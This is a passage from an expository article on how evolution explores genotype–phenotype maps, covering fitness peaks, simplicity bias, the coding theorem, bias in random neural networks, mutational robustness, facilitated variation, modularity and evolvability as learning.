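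Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, connected this to Wagner's count of shapes. Take a connected piece of a neutral set from which single mutations can reach E other outcomes. If fitness is random, the piece is a peak only if its own outcome is the fittest of the E + 1, so

chance of being a peak = 1 / (E + 1).

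A piece with 19 other outcomes within reach has a 1 in 20 chance of being a peak, while a piece with 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Robustness lowers this chance only indirectly, because robust outcomes tend to have more alternatives within reach.

The details of the map still matter. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules can determine the success of adaptive RNA evolution* compared RNA's natural pairing rules with nine alternatives by simulating populations on 200 random landscapes for each set of rules. On average, more than 80% of populations reached the highest fitness under the natural rules and two of the alternatives. Four sets of rules did clearly worse.

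### A path that exists and a path that populations take

For biomorphs, accessible paths to a target figure usually exist if figures more like the target are fitter, but Srivastava and colleagues report that very few simulated populations reached the target. On average, 68% of simulated walks ended on a local peak. The other 32% were still wandering after a million steps, typically on a large plateau of equally fit genotypes, so neutral sets can hinder a population's search as well as help it.

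A path can also be too long to be useful. Theorists have constructed landscapes that have a single peak and no local traps but still take extremely long to climb. In one with only 120 sites, a population that completed one step every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Nobody knows whether any real landscapes are like this.

The number of peaks is therefore a poor measure of how easily a population can reach high fitness. *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis* (Chaturvedi, 2026) gives further evidence of this from a study of trade-offs, in which improving one trait tends to worsen another. Each simulated genotype is a string of 0s and 1s that passes through several layers of processing to produce traits. Each unit in a layer takes the majority vote of three units in the previous layer, with some votes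 reversed. Fitness is the average of two traits, which either conflict or are unrelated.

For genotypes of 4,096 digits, maps with 32 layers were highly navigable, meaning that uphill paths nearly always led from low fitness to high. Maps with 8 layers had the fewest local peaks, but paths to high fitness were much less common. In these shallow maps, the trade-off helped by making successful paths shorter and easier to find, although each improvement was smaller. It made little difference in deeper maps.

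Chaturvedi required every step to raise fitness, so her paths exclude neutral mutations, which are the majority in her model. Neutral steps made a big difference in the models of RNA and proteins, and allowing them here might change which maps look difficult. She also let at most 32 of the digits mutate, to keep the search manageable.

Whole organisms are harder still to study. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, and Papkou and colleagues varied nine of them in the presence of one drug. Such small landscapes may make evolution look harder than it is, because adding more sites could create new routes around a valley of low fitness. They may also make it look easier, because a change that improves one enzyme can cause harm elsewhere in the cell. In the RNA models, fitness depends only on a molecule's shape, and nobody has a comparable map from complete genomes to the traits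 of organisms.

Most of these studies also assume that fitness values stay fixed and that beneficial mutations spread through a population one at a time. But in a large population, a slightly harmful mutant can persist long enough to acquire a second mutation that makes it fitter than the original, so the population can cross a fitness valley even when there is no accessible path. According to Srivastava and colleagues, sex speeds up the climb to a nearby peak by bringing together beneficial mutations from different individuals, but then makes the peak harder to leave by breaking up the rare combinations that would lead away from it.

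## Why are simple outcomes more common than complex ones?

In the model molecule with 20 sites, shapes that depend on fewer sites are more common. They are also easier to describe, because the description only has to list the letters at those sites. We might therefore expect common outcomes to be simple. Researchers have found this tendency in RNA, protein complexes, models of gene regulation and neural networks with random parameters, although many simple outcomes are rare.

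### A machine fed random bits

The theory comes from computer science. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain it with monkeys typing at random. On a keyboard with M keys, a monkey has a 1 in M<sup>1000</sup> chance of typing the 1,000-digit string 010101… directly. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey needs only the 21 characters `print "01" 500 times;` and the chance rises to 1 in M<sup>21</sup>. A string with no pattern has no such short program, so it is much less likely to be produced.

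The precise version uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It reads a series of coin tosses as a program written in 0s and 1s. No complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so it is always clear where a program ends. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and the probability of getting an output x is therefore

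P(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>, summed over every program p that produces x.

The shortest of these programs has length K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x. It alone contributes 2<sup>−K(x)</sup>, so P(x) can't be lower than this. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that all the longer programs together raise it by at most a constant factor, C:

2<sup>−K(x)</sup> ≤ P(x) ≤ C × 2<sup>−K(x)</sup>.

According to the coding theorem, an output with a complexity of 10 bits is about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as likely as one with a complexity of 30 bits, ignoring a constant factor.

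A particular simple output is likelier than a particular complex one, but a typical output need not be simple. There can be about a million times as many outputs with a complexity of 30 bits as there are simple ones, so as a group they may be just as common. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) give the same warning about their own version of the theorem in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*.

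An output's complexity depends on the machine that runs the programs. On a machine built so that the single digit 1 is a complete program that prints *Hamlet*, *Hamlet* would be extremely simple. However, the complexities on any two universal machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program of fixed length can make one machine imitate the other. If that program takes 100 bits, the difference hardly matters for outputs with complexities in the millions of bits, but it could change the predicted probability of a short output by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>. RNA shapes and the functions of small networks take only tens or hundreds of bits to write down, so for them the theorem is little more than a reason to look for a pattern.

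Two other obstacles are that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string and that RNA folding is not a universal computer.

### A bound for ordinary maps

Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a weaker result for maps that are not universal computers. For a randomly chosen configuration, they proposed that the probability of an outcome x is roughly limited by

P(x) ≤ 2<sup>−(aK̃(x) + b)</sup>,

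where K̃(x) is an estimate of the outcome's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on x.

Anyone who knows the map could run every configuration through it and list the outcomes with their probabilities. They could then give each outcome a code name, using short names for common outcomes, as Morse code uses a single dot for E. A standard coding scheme gives an outcome of probability P a name of about 1 + log<sub>2</sub>(1/P) bits, so an outcome that occurs one time in eight gets a name of about 4 bits. The rules of the map and the code name together fully describe the outcome. If the rules are short, every common outcome has a short description, so a complex outcome, which has no short description, can't be common.

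The argument puts an upper bound on the probability of complex outcomes, but a simple outcome can still be rare.

For RNA molecules of 55 letters, Dingle and colleagues used a = 0.32 and b = 3.2. Take two shapes with estimated complexities of 50 and 100:

P ≤ 2<sup>−(0.32 × 50 + 3.2)</sup> = 2<sup>−19.2</sup>, or about 1 in 600,000

P ≤ 2<sup>−(0.32 × 100 + 3.2)</sup> = 2<sup>−35.2</sup>, or about 1 in 40 billion.

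Raising the complexity by 50 lowers the ceiling by a factor of about 65,000. The team estimated *a* by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible shapes by the highest complexity a shape can have. There are about 10<sup>13</sup> shapes, so the logarithm is about 43. This estimate didn't require measuring how common any shape was. The team used sampled data to set *b*, but the prediction was still reasonable with *b* set to zero.

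To estimate complexity, they mostly used a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which is related to the methods that shrink computer files. The method reads a string from one end and cuts it into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it no longer repeats something earlier in the string. The string 0101010101010101 gives three pieces: 0, then 1, then all the rest, which repeats the 01 pattern. The complexity is the number of pieces, averaged over both reading directions, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. This string has 16 digits and gives three pieces in either direction, so its complexity is 3 × 4 = 12. A string of the same length without a pattern breaks into more pieces, so its complexity is higher.

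The bound comes with five conditions:

- The rules of the map are simple, and don't get much more complicated as the system gets bigger.
- There are far more configurations than outcomes.
- There are many outcomes.
- The map is not linear, since linear maps don't favour any outcome.
- The map doesn't produce many outcomes like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to a compression method.

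Some of these conditions rule out trivial cases. If a map gives the same simple outcome for every configuration, there are no other outcomes to compare it with. A map that gives a different outcome for every configuration also obeys the bound, with suitable constants, because all its outcomes are equally rare. So obeying the bound is not enough to establish a preference for simplicity. Probabilities must also differ greatly, and the high ones must belong to simple outcomes.

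The first condition separates simplicity bias from bias in general. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32-by-32 grid with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied strings of 32 digits by it, and turned each resulting number into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outcomes, yet the common outcomes were no simpler than the rare ones. The grid's 1,024 random entries largely determine which outcomes are common. The team also built grids by writing one row and shifting it by one place for each new row. With these grids, simple outcomes were more common, but only when the first row was itself very simple.

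These conditions are only a guide. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, nobody has yet determined which systems show simplicity bias and which don't.

### Simple but rare

Many simple outcomes have probabilities far below the ceiling. For example, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the chance of ten heads in a row is about 35% and the chance of ten tails is 1 in 10 billion. These are the most and least likely sequences of ten flips, even though they are equally simple.

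Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, studied the problem of simple but rare outcomes in four systems. They consider it more serious than the choice of machine, because it doesn't go away as outcomes become more complex. One system was a set of World Bank statistics, such as a country's yearly figures. They turned each series into 16 digits, writing 1 for a value above the series' average and 0 for one below it. Anything that grows steadily gives a string like 0000000111111111. A string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle has the same estimated complexity, but it was about 1,000 times rarer because it requires one very low value among many high ones.

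Each system makes some simple patterns hard to produce. For example, a regular RNA shape with many isolated pairs has a short description, but it hardly ever forms because it is physically unstable. In three of the four systems, strings that switched between 0 and 1 many times were also rarer than equally complex strings that switched only a few times. Part of the apparent bias toward simplicity may therefore be a bias toward strings with few switches.

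Random configurations seldom produce outcomes far below the ceiling. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains that such outcomes come from unusually simple configurations, while most configurations are complex. Alaskandarani and Dingle show that all outcomes at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a total probability of at most about 2<sup>1−Δ</sup>, up to a constant factor. For outcomes at least 10 bits below, which are at least 1,000 times rarer than the ceiling allows, that limit is about 1 in 500, ignoring the constant. The ceiling is therefore a good estimate of the probability of an outcome produced at random, but a poor one for an outcome picked from a list of all possible outcomes.

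Alaskandarani and Dingle measured the difference by taking pairs of outcomes and predicting that the simpler one would be more common. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| System | Right when the pairs came from random configurations | Right when the pairs came from a list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A very limited kind of computer | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank statistics | 81% | 80% |
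| RNA shapes | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The last column is probably too favourable for every system except the first, because the lists lacked many of the rarest outcomes. Still, the predictions used only the outcomes' complexities, so being right about four times in five is impressive.

### Proteins, RNA and the yeast cell

Many proteins work in groups, binding to each other at matching surfaces. Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 of these groups from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures. They measured each group's complexity by the number of different surfaces it needs. A ring of six identical proteins needs only two, because each protein binds the next with one surface and the previous one with another. An irregular group of six needs more. The most common groups of six had few kinds of surface and were highly symmetric.

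Symmetric structures can become common even when natural selection doesn't favor them, though selection might also contribute if symmetric complexes work better. In a simulation of the evolution of self-assembling square tiles, every cluster of 16 tiles had the same fitness. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile clusters look the same after a quarter turn, but those 17 made up about 30% of the clusters that took over the simulated populations.

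Selection for symmetry is therefore not needed to produce the pattern. Johnston and colleagues also conclude that bias in what mutation produces is the main reason for symmetry in real protein complexes, but the simulation can't establish that. Flat tiles are a crude model of proteins, and the team accepts that the close match between the two sets of frequencies is probably partly luck. The Protein Data Bank contains only structures that researchers chose to study and managed to solve, and these may not be typical of nature.

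The evidence from RNA is better because individual shapes can be compared. Molecules of 30 letters have about 3 million possible shapes, and Johnston and colleagues found only 17,603 of them in a database of natural RNA. They estimated how often random sequences would produce each of these shapes, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with how often the shapes occurred in the database. For molecules of 100 letters, with shapes grouped into broad types, the correlation was 0.92. Simple shapes were more common than complex ones in both nature and the random samples. Selection alone could explain this only if it favoured shapes in much the same proportions as random sequences produce them.

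Related molecules tend to share a shape, which could inflate the natural counts, but removing clear repeats from the database made little difference to the correlation. A random sequence is unlikely to do a useful job in a cell, so selection presumably still favoured each natural molecule for what it does, but the shapes it favoured seem to be among those that mutation produces most often. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* argues that if evolution started again, much the same range of RNA shapes should appear, whereas land vertebrates might not end up with five digits on each limb, since that number may reflect an accident of history.

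Johnston and colleagues also studied a model of how yeast cells control their division, which has 60 equations and 156 parameters. They drew 5 million random sets of parameters and, for each set, recorded how the amount of one important pair of molecules rose and fell over a cycle. Simple curves were far more common than complex ones, and the natural curve was both the simplest and the most common they found. However, the sampling favoured the natural curve, because they drew each parameter from a range around its natural value, between a quarter of that value and twice it.

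### Why simple biomorphs are common

Dawkins's biomorphs show the link between simplicity and free sites. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* examines a version in which about 46 million genotypes produce nearly 10 million distinguishable figures. About 9 million of these figures come from only two genotypes each, while a few come from 100,000 or more. None of the common figures is complex, though some simple ones are rare.

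Much of this comes from the ninth gene, which sets the number of growth stages. A figure with one stage uses only one of the other eight genes, and each further stage, up to the fourth, uses two more. Every gene has seven possible values, so each of those stages makes a figure 7 × 7 = 49 times rarer, and it also adds lines. Figures that use more genes are therefore both more complex and rarer.

That can't be the whole explanation, because simple figures were still more common when the researchers fixed the ninth gene. A plain vertical line, for example, can come from many combinations of overlapping lines of different lengths, whereas a more elaborate figure needs lines with particular proportions.

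The bias also disappears among the figures that people find most interesting. Most of those that Dawkins chose to illustrate are complex and probably have only about two genotypes each, so mutation is not much more likely to produce one of them than another.

### From random genotypes to mutations

All these measurements concern genotypes drawn at random from the whole space, whereas a mutation changes a parent that already exists. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a version of the bound for this case. The probability that a mutation turns outcome x into outcome y is limited by

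P(x → y) ≤ 2<sup>−(aK̃(y|x) + b)</sup>,

where K̃(y|x) is the extra information needed to describe y to someone who already has x. They estimated it by joining the two descriptions, measuring the complexity of the result, and subtracting the complexity of x alone. It is low if y is simple, but also if y is complex and closely resembles x. So mutations should mostly produce outcomes that are simple or familiar.

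The team tried this on models of five systems: a daily biological rhythm, a gene network, the teeth of ringed seals, self-assembling tiles and folding proteins. The predicted tendency appeared in all of them except perhaps the proteins, but few of the models passed all three of the team's increasingly difficult tests. The formula roughly predicts which changes are likely, but detailed knowledge of a system gives better predictions.

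The same tendency seems to appear in bodies as well as molecules. Johnston and colleagues cite research on teeth and leaf shapes in which mutations simplified a form more often than they made it more complex. But they expect little bias in traits that depend on many genes with small effects, such as human height.

### The arrival of the frequent

Schaper and Louis argued in 2014 that selection often can't correct a bias in which variants mutation produces, because selection can only act on variants that have already appeared. A common, moderately fit outcome can therefore take over a population before a rarer, fitter one appears, an effect they called "the arrival of the frequent".

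Suppose that mutations can produce two improvements. Mutations produce improvement 1 with probability φ<sub>1</sub>, and it raises fitness by a fraction s<sub>1</sub>. For improvement 2 the figures are φ<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>. Even a beneficial mutant usually dies out by bad luck while it is rare, and in a standard model its chance of taking over is about 2s when s is small. If mutations are rare enough for each mutant's fate to be settled before the next arrives,

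chance that improvement 1 takes over first ≈ φ<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> / (φ<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub>).

Frequency and advantage count equally in this formula, but frequencies can differ far more than advantages do. If improvement 2 has ten times the advantage of improvement 1, but improvement 1 arises 1,000 times as often, improvement 1 takes over first 99% of the time.

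Simulated biomorphs show how large the differences can be. In a population of 2,000 with no selection, one common figure had about seven copies in an average generation. A figure of middling frequency appeared about once every 28 generations, and a rare one appeared twice in 100,000 generations. However useful the rare figure might have been, it would almost never have been present for selection to favour.

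The researchers then added selection. They started a population on one figure, made two others fitter, and made all the rest fatal. For a range of fitness values, the more frequent of the two fitter figures took over first, even though the other was fitter still.

They chose conditions that made this likely. Mutations were rare, averaging fewer than one per generation in the whole population. No single mutation could turn the common improvement into the better one, so a population that had settled on the common one was stuck there. In a large population with many mutations, both improvements would soon be present and the fitter one would usually win. The effect is therefore strongest when useful mutations are scarce and outcomes differ greatly in frequency.

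How likely a mutation is to produce a particular outcome also depends on the starting point. For one fairly common biomorph, 99.997% of the other figures were more than one mutation away, regardless of how common they were in the space as a whole. A figure produced by only two genotypes has at most 36 different mutations, which is too few for any outcome to be thousands of times more likely than another.

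### Random neural networks

The random grid's lack of simplicity bias isn't evidence against simplicity bias in neural networks, even though their weights are also a grid of numbers. The grid's random numbers were part of the map's rules, whereas a network's random weights are the configuration. The network's rules are the arrangement of its units, which is easy to describe.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran an early test in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven inputs, two layers of 40 units, and one output, with every input and output either 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 binary digits can record the network's output for all of them. This means there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible functions. They drew 100 million random settings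 of the parameters, without any training, and counted how often each function came up.

If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have appeared twice. In fact some were many orders of magnitude more common than that, and the common ones were simple. The bound fitted with a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0. A function that gives the same output for every input has an estimated complexity of log<sub>2</sub> 128 = 7, so its ceiling is

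2<sup>−0.38 × 7</sup> ≈ 16%.

A function with a complexity of 70 has a probability of at most about 1 in 100 million, so a sample of this size would contain it about once at most, on average. The network could compute complex functions, even though they were rare. The team picked 1,000 functions at random, nearly all of which would have been complex, and trained the network to reproduce each of them perfectly.

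Part of this preference is unsurprising, because a network can easily compute a constant function. For instance, one large parameter may push the output the same way whatever the inputs are. Networks may also be more likely to compute functions that give similar answers to similar inputs, which *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) counts as another form of simplicity. A function can lack this property and still have a short description. Deciding whether an odd number of the inputs are 1 takes only a few words to describe, but changing any single input reverses the answer. A network biased towards functions that give similar answers to similar inputs will seldom compute this one by chance, so it is probably simple to describe but rare.

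The preference also depends on how the network is built, especially on its activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. If the units pass on positive totals and output zero otherwise, the overall size of the weights can be irrelevant. In such a network with no parameters besides its weights, doubling every weight multiplies the final total by a positive number, so its sign stays the same. If that sign determines whether the network outputs 0 or 1, the function doesn't change either.

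Units whose output levels off at a maximum and a minimum behave differently, because large weights turn them almost into switches that a small difference in the input can flip. Each layer can then enlarge the differences it receives from the previous layer, until nearly identical inputs give unrelated outputs and the function looks random. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* discusses a case in which the probabilities of different functions approach equality. The bound still holds there, but it allows simple functions far higher probabilities than they actually have, so a network can satisfy it while having almost no preference for simplicity.

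Adding layers to a network can weaken or strengthen its preference for simple outcomes. Extra layers of switch-like units give small differences more chances to grow, which should weaken the preference. But Valle Pérez and colleagues found signs of a stronger preference in deeper networks trained on a standard set of small photographs, though the training itself could have added a preference for simplicity.

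## How does a system come to vary in useful ways?

Random changes tend to produce simple outcomes, but a simple outcome can still be useless. Whether mutations tend to help depends partly on a population's position in its neutral set and partly on the genotype–phenotype map. Evolution can change the position and, in some systems, the map. Physics fixes how a given RNA sequence folds, but genes control how an embryo develops, so a mutation in one of those genes can change the effects of later mutations.

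### Drift towards robustness

The mechanism with the fewest requirements does not involve selection for useful variation. Suppose that all members of a neutral set are equally fit and that every mutation out of the set is fatal. A fragile member then loses more of its offspring to mutation than a robust one. Over many generations, the population gathers in the robust parts of the set, even though every living member reproduces at the same rate.

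Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out how far this goes. Let P<sub>s</sub> be the share of the population that has sequence s, once a large population has settled down. Then

D × P<sub>s</sub> = Σ P<sub>t</sub>, summed over every neighbour t of s that is also in the neutral set,

where D is the average number of neutral neighbours per individual. A sequence is common if its neighbours are common, because they keep supplying it with mutants.

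In a neutral set of three sequences in a row, A–B–C, the members of an evenly spread population would have 1.33 neutral neighbours on average. The equation instead puts 41% of the population at B, which has two neutral neighbours, and 29% at each end, so the average rises to 1.41.

The gain was larger for RNA. The team simulated molecules of 18 letters on a connected piece of a neutral set. The piece contains 51,028 sequences, each with 54 neighbours, of which an average of 12.0 are also in the piece. The equation predicts that the population average will rise to 15.7, and simulated populations of 10,000 reached that figure whether they started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24. Robustness was therefore about 29%, compared with 22% for a population spread evenly across the piece.

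This works only if each generation produces many mutants. A population that produces far fewer than one mutant per generation moves through the set as a block, one step at a time, and spends equal time at every member, so it gains no extra robustness. In the simulations, the full effect required about 500 mutants per generation.

*Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applies the same theory to proteins. It estimates that about 51% of single-letter mutations would be neutral in a large population, more than the average over the whole neutral set. *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008) finds that mixing the genes of two parents also concentrates populations in the robust regions of randomly generated neutral sets.

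Robust parents must also tend to have robust offspring. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) shows that the effect disappears under "house of cards" mutation, where a mutant's properties are unrelated to its parent's.

The same process trapped Smerlak's simulated words at the well-connected centre of the word network. It makes mutations less harmful but doesn't steer them towards useful changes, although robustness can sometimes speed up adaptation.

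### Old parts under new control

The best-known account of useful variation in whole animals is *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* by Gerhart and Kirschner (2007). They argue that animals evolve new traits mainly by changing when, where and how strongly they use old components. About 79% of mouse genes have sequences that date from before the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. These genes include the ones for copying DNA, moving cells and passing signals between cells.

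Most changes to the working parts of these genes are lethal. Gerhart and Kirschner nevertheless think these genes help evolution, because the old processes have properties that make a change in their regulation likely to produce a viable animal.

One of these properties is weak linkage, meaning that the signal that starts a process carries little information about what the process should do. The response is already built into the cell, which normally suppresses it until the signal lifts the suppression. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold described a small group of cells in the embryo that causes nearby cells to form the nervous system. These cells secrete a few substances that block an inhibitor, and the nearby cells then make nervous tissue by themselves, without the detailed instructions that biologists had assumed they received. A mutation can move, strengthen or replace such a simple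 signal without rebuilding the response.

The underlying mechanism of sex determination is similar across vertebrates, but the signal that triggers it can be replaced. In some reptiles and fish, temperature or the social surroundings determine whether an embryo becomes male or female, while in other species a chromosome does.

Other old processes work by exploration. To connect nerves to muscles, for example, an embryo sends out more nerve fibres than it needs, in random directions. Those that happen to reach a muscle receive a protein that keeps them alive, and the rest shrink back. This works wherever the muscle is, so it still works if a mutation has moved the muscle.

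When a forelimb evolved into a wing, its bones changed in length and thickness, and the muscles, nerves and blood vessels could adjust without matching mutations of their own. The early limb bud contains only the cells that will form bone and the deep layer of skin. Muscle cells migrate in later and position themselves relative to those cells. Nerve fibres follow and survive where they meet muscle. Blood vessels grow towards any tissue that is short of oxygen. If a mutation lengthens a bone, the other tissues adjust to it as the limb develops, so the limb still works.

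Embryos also keep changes local by dividing themselves into compartments. An insect embryo has about 100 compartments and a vertebrate embryo perhaps 200, each with its own set of active control genes. Fruit flies use the same process to make legs in the thorax and mouthparts in the head, and the results differ because different control genes are active in each place. A mutation can change how one compartment uses the process without disturbing the others.

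Researchers compared embryos of two species of Darwin's finches, one with a heavy, nutcracker-like beak and one with a small, pointed beak. In the heavy-beaked species, the cells that form the beak made a signalling protein called Bmp earlier and in larger amounts. When the researchers added Bmp to the same cells in chicken embryos, the chicks grew deep, broad beaks whose parts fitted together and joined the skull properly. Raising the level of another protein, calmodulin, made the beak longer. Many different mutations could alter the strength of the Bmp signal, since it depends on how much of the protein cells make, how fast it breaks down, and how many receptors and blockers there are.

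This is good evidence that a simple change can produce a coordinated beak. It doesn't establish how many mutations separated the finches, or that the first birds with heavier beaks got them in one step. Whether a coordinated beak is a better one also depends on which seeds are available. The theory mainly explains why large changes can be viable.

Gerhart and Kirschner ask whether their theory is testable or only a story told after the fact. They predict that biologists will keep finding small regulatory changes behind new traits, and that other tissues will adjust when experimenters make such changes. But they also accept almost any genetic route to a regulatory change, including a single rare mutation, so relatively few findings would contradict the theory.

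### Modules that match the task

Compartments are an example of modularity. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* defines a module as a group of elements that interact mostly with one another. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg had made the idea central to evolvability in 1996, in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*. They called a genotype–phenotype map modular if each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function.

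A mutation that improves one trait is less likely to cause harm elsewhere if it disturbs few other traits. Suppose, for illustration, that each disturbed trait has an independent 90% chance of coming through unharmed. The chance that all of them do is 12% if the mutation disturbs 20 traits, but 81% if it disturbs only two.

But some traits should change together, such as the upper and lower halves of a beak or the left and right legs. Modularity therefore helps only if the modules match the traits that need to change separately. It is not obvious how an organism could acquire the right modules before needing them.

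Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, suggested that changing environments can provide it, if they keep posing the same subproblems in different combinations. They simulated the evolution of small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Every 20 generations the goal could switch to a related one, such as

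(x EQ y) OR (w XOR z),

where EQ is true if its inputs are the same. This switch reverses the right answer for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. The team compared these circuits with others that evolved towards a single fixed goal, and ran similar experiments on RNA, with target shapes that differed in one section.

After a few thousand generations under changing goals, populations could adapt to a switch of goal with one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Populations evolved under a fixed goal needed about five times as many. Circuits evolved under changing goals had separate parts for each subproblem, and a mutation in one part disturbed the others about a quarter as much as in circuits evolved under a fixed goal. In RNA, a change to a single letter could flip a whole section between a closed hairpin and an open loop.

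So far this shows only memory, because the populations had met those goals before, so the team also tried new goals. In each test, the two kinds of population started in equal numbers and competed. When the new goal combined familiar subproblems in a new way, descendants of the populations from changing goals took over in about 75% of runs for circuits and 68% for RNA. When one subproblem was entirely new, they won about 70% of circuit runs but had no clear advantage in RNA. When the goal was chosen at random, each side won equally often. The no-free-lunch theorems predict something like this, since past success does not help with a problem that shares no structure with earlier ones.

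The populations from changing goals were less robust and less genetically varied than the others. Van Nimwegen's team had found that a population under constant conditions moves towards the centre of its neutral set. Under changing goals, the populations seemed to sit at the edge, next to the neutral sets for goals they had faced before. Their useful variation came from being close to these alternatives, which also made them less robust.

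The adaptable circuits also usually contained more logic gates than the task required. When Parter and colleagues then held the goal fixed and slightly favoured smaller circuits, the circuits' capacity for useful variation fell sharply within a few tens of generations.

### Selection has no view of the future

That quick loss illustrates the main objection to explaining evolvability by selection. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces best now. It does not maintain a feature that will help only a thousand generations from now, and will remove it if it reduces reproduction in the meantime.

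In *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (2007), the geneticist Michael Lynch says that biologists interpret almost everything as an adaptation. He argues that many features of genomes and development are hard to explain without mutation and genetic drift, the random change in how common each variant is, which is strongest in small populations. He thinks complexity, modularity and evolvability may be by-products of such processes, and that no one should assume they evolved for their benefits. *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reports his criticism of recent theories of complexity that leave out mutation and drift.

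Lynch is right that usefulness alone doesn't show why a feature evolved. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) provides an example. In its simulations, selection rewarded networks for performing well and for keeping their connections few and short. These networks became much more modular than networks selected for performance alone, and adapted more readily, although selection had not rewarded modularity or adaptability.

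A feature can be a by-product and still make variation more useful. Gerhart and Kirschner regard facilitated variation as a by-product. They think selection favoured robust, adaptable processes because these helped individual animals cope with changing conditions inside and outside the body. Movement towards the robust parts of a neutral set is also a by-product, of selection against defective offspring. Genetic drift doesn't cause this movement, which fails to occur in the small populations where drift is strongest.

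Calling evolvability a by-product leaves a further question open, which is why a by-product of past selection should suit future conditions.

### Learning from past environments

A learning algorithm faces the same difficulty, because it has no access to the data that will later test it. It can still do well on the test if the training data and the test data share regularities that its model can represent. *How evolution learns to generalise* treats the evolution of evolvability as this kind of learning, with earlier environments as the training data.

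*Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulation that shows how a system could come to vary in useful ways. Each simulated organism has 100 traits and a genotype with two parts. One part sets the starting value of each trait, and the other sets how strongly each gene raises or lowers the activity of every other gene during development. At first the genes don't interact, so each one controls only its own trait. The interactions evolve much more slowly than the starting values.

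We can picture the traits as pixels in a small black-and-white image. Fitness depends on pairs of neighbouring pixels, some of which should match and some of which should differ. Of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible images, only a pattern of concentric squares and its negative satisfy every pair. Evolution tends to get stuck on images that combine patches of the pattern with patches of its negative. The pairs within each patch are already satisfied, so improving the image means changing a whole patch at once.

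The team let a population climb to a local peak, then scrambled the starting values and let it climb again, 1,600 times in all. The scrambling represents periods when the traits don't matter and drift freely. The interactions carried over from one climb to the next. The researchers then froze the interactions and tried 1,000 random starting points. The population reached the best possible image from all of them. Without interactions, it never reached that image in 1,000 attempts.

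Selection never rewarded this ability directly. On each peak, it favoured interactions that strengthened existing combinations of traits, because those interactions made the current organism fitter. As a side effect, more genotypes developed into the same image or similar ones. When interactions evolved for a single target image, about 90% of random starting values developed into it.

Over many different peaks, the effects partly cancel. Suppose two neighbouring pixels should match, and do so on 80% of the peaks. If each match adds 1 to the interaction between them and each mismatch subtracts 1, the average is +0.6. If two distant pixels match on only half of the peaks, the average is zero. The interactions therefore come to reflect what the peaks have in common. A mutation that used to flip one pixel can now flip a whole patch, and a population can leave what used to be a local peak. (The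 numbers are invented, and the simulated interactions grew by mutation and selection, but the averaging works in much the same way.)

This counters the claim that selection for present fitness can never improve future adaptation. It is also partly consistent with Lynch's view that evolvability is a side effect, although here it is a side effect of selection rather than genetic drift.

The conditions are demanding, however. The population has to meet the same landscape repeatedly, from different starting points. Traits have to change faster than the interactions between them. The interactions must also be able to represent the landscape's structure. Here they were well suited to it, because fitness depended on pairs of traits and the interactions also linked pairs.

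The evolved interactions helped less when the team assigned the pairwise preferences at random, so that no image could satisfy all of them. In these random landscapes, the interactions mainly helped populations find the best images more reliably, whereas in the orderly landscape they led to better images than any found without them.

The simulation also tested populations only on the landscape where they had evolved, so although they found a peak they might never have visited, they didn't face a new environment. The evidence from Parter's team is more relevant to new environments. In that work, the benefit vanished when new goals had nothing in common with old ones.

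### Bacteria that switch back and forth

Andreas Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence that selection can favour evolvability itself. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) then reported a three-year experiment in which selection did favour it.

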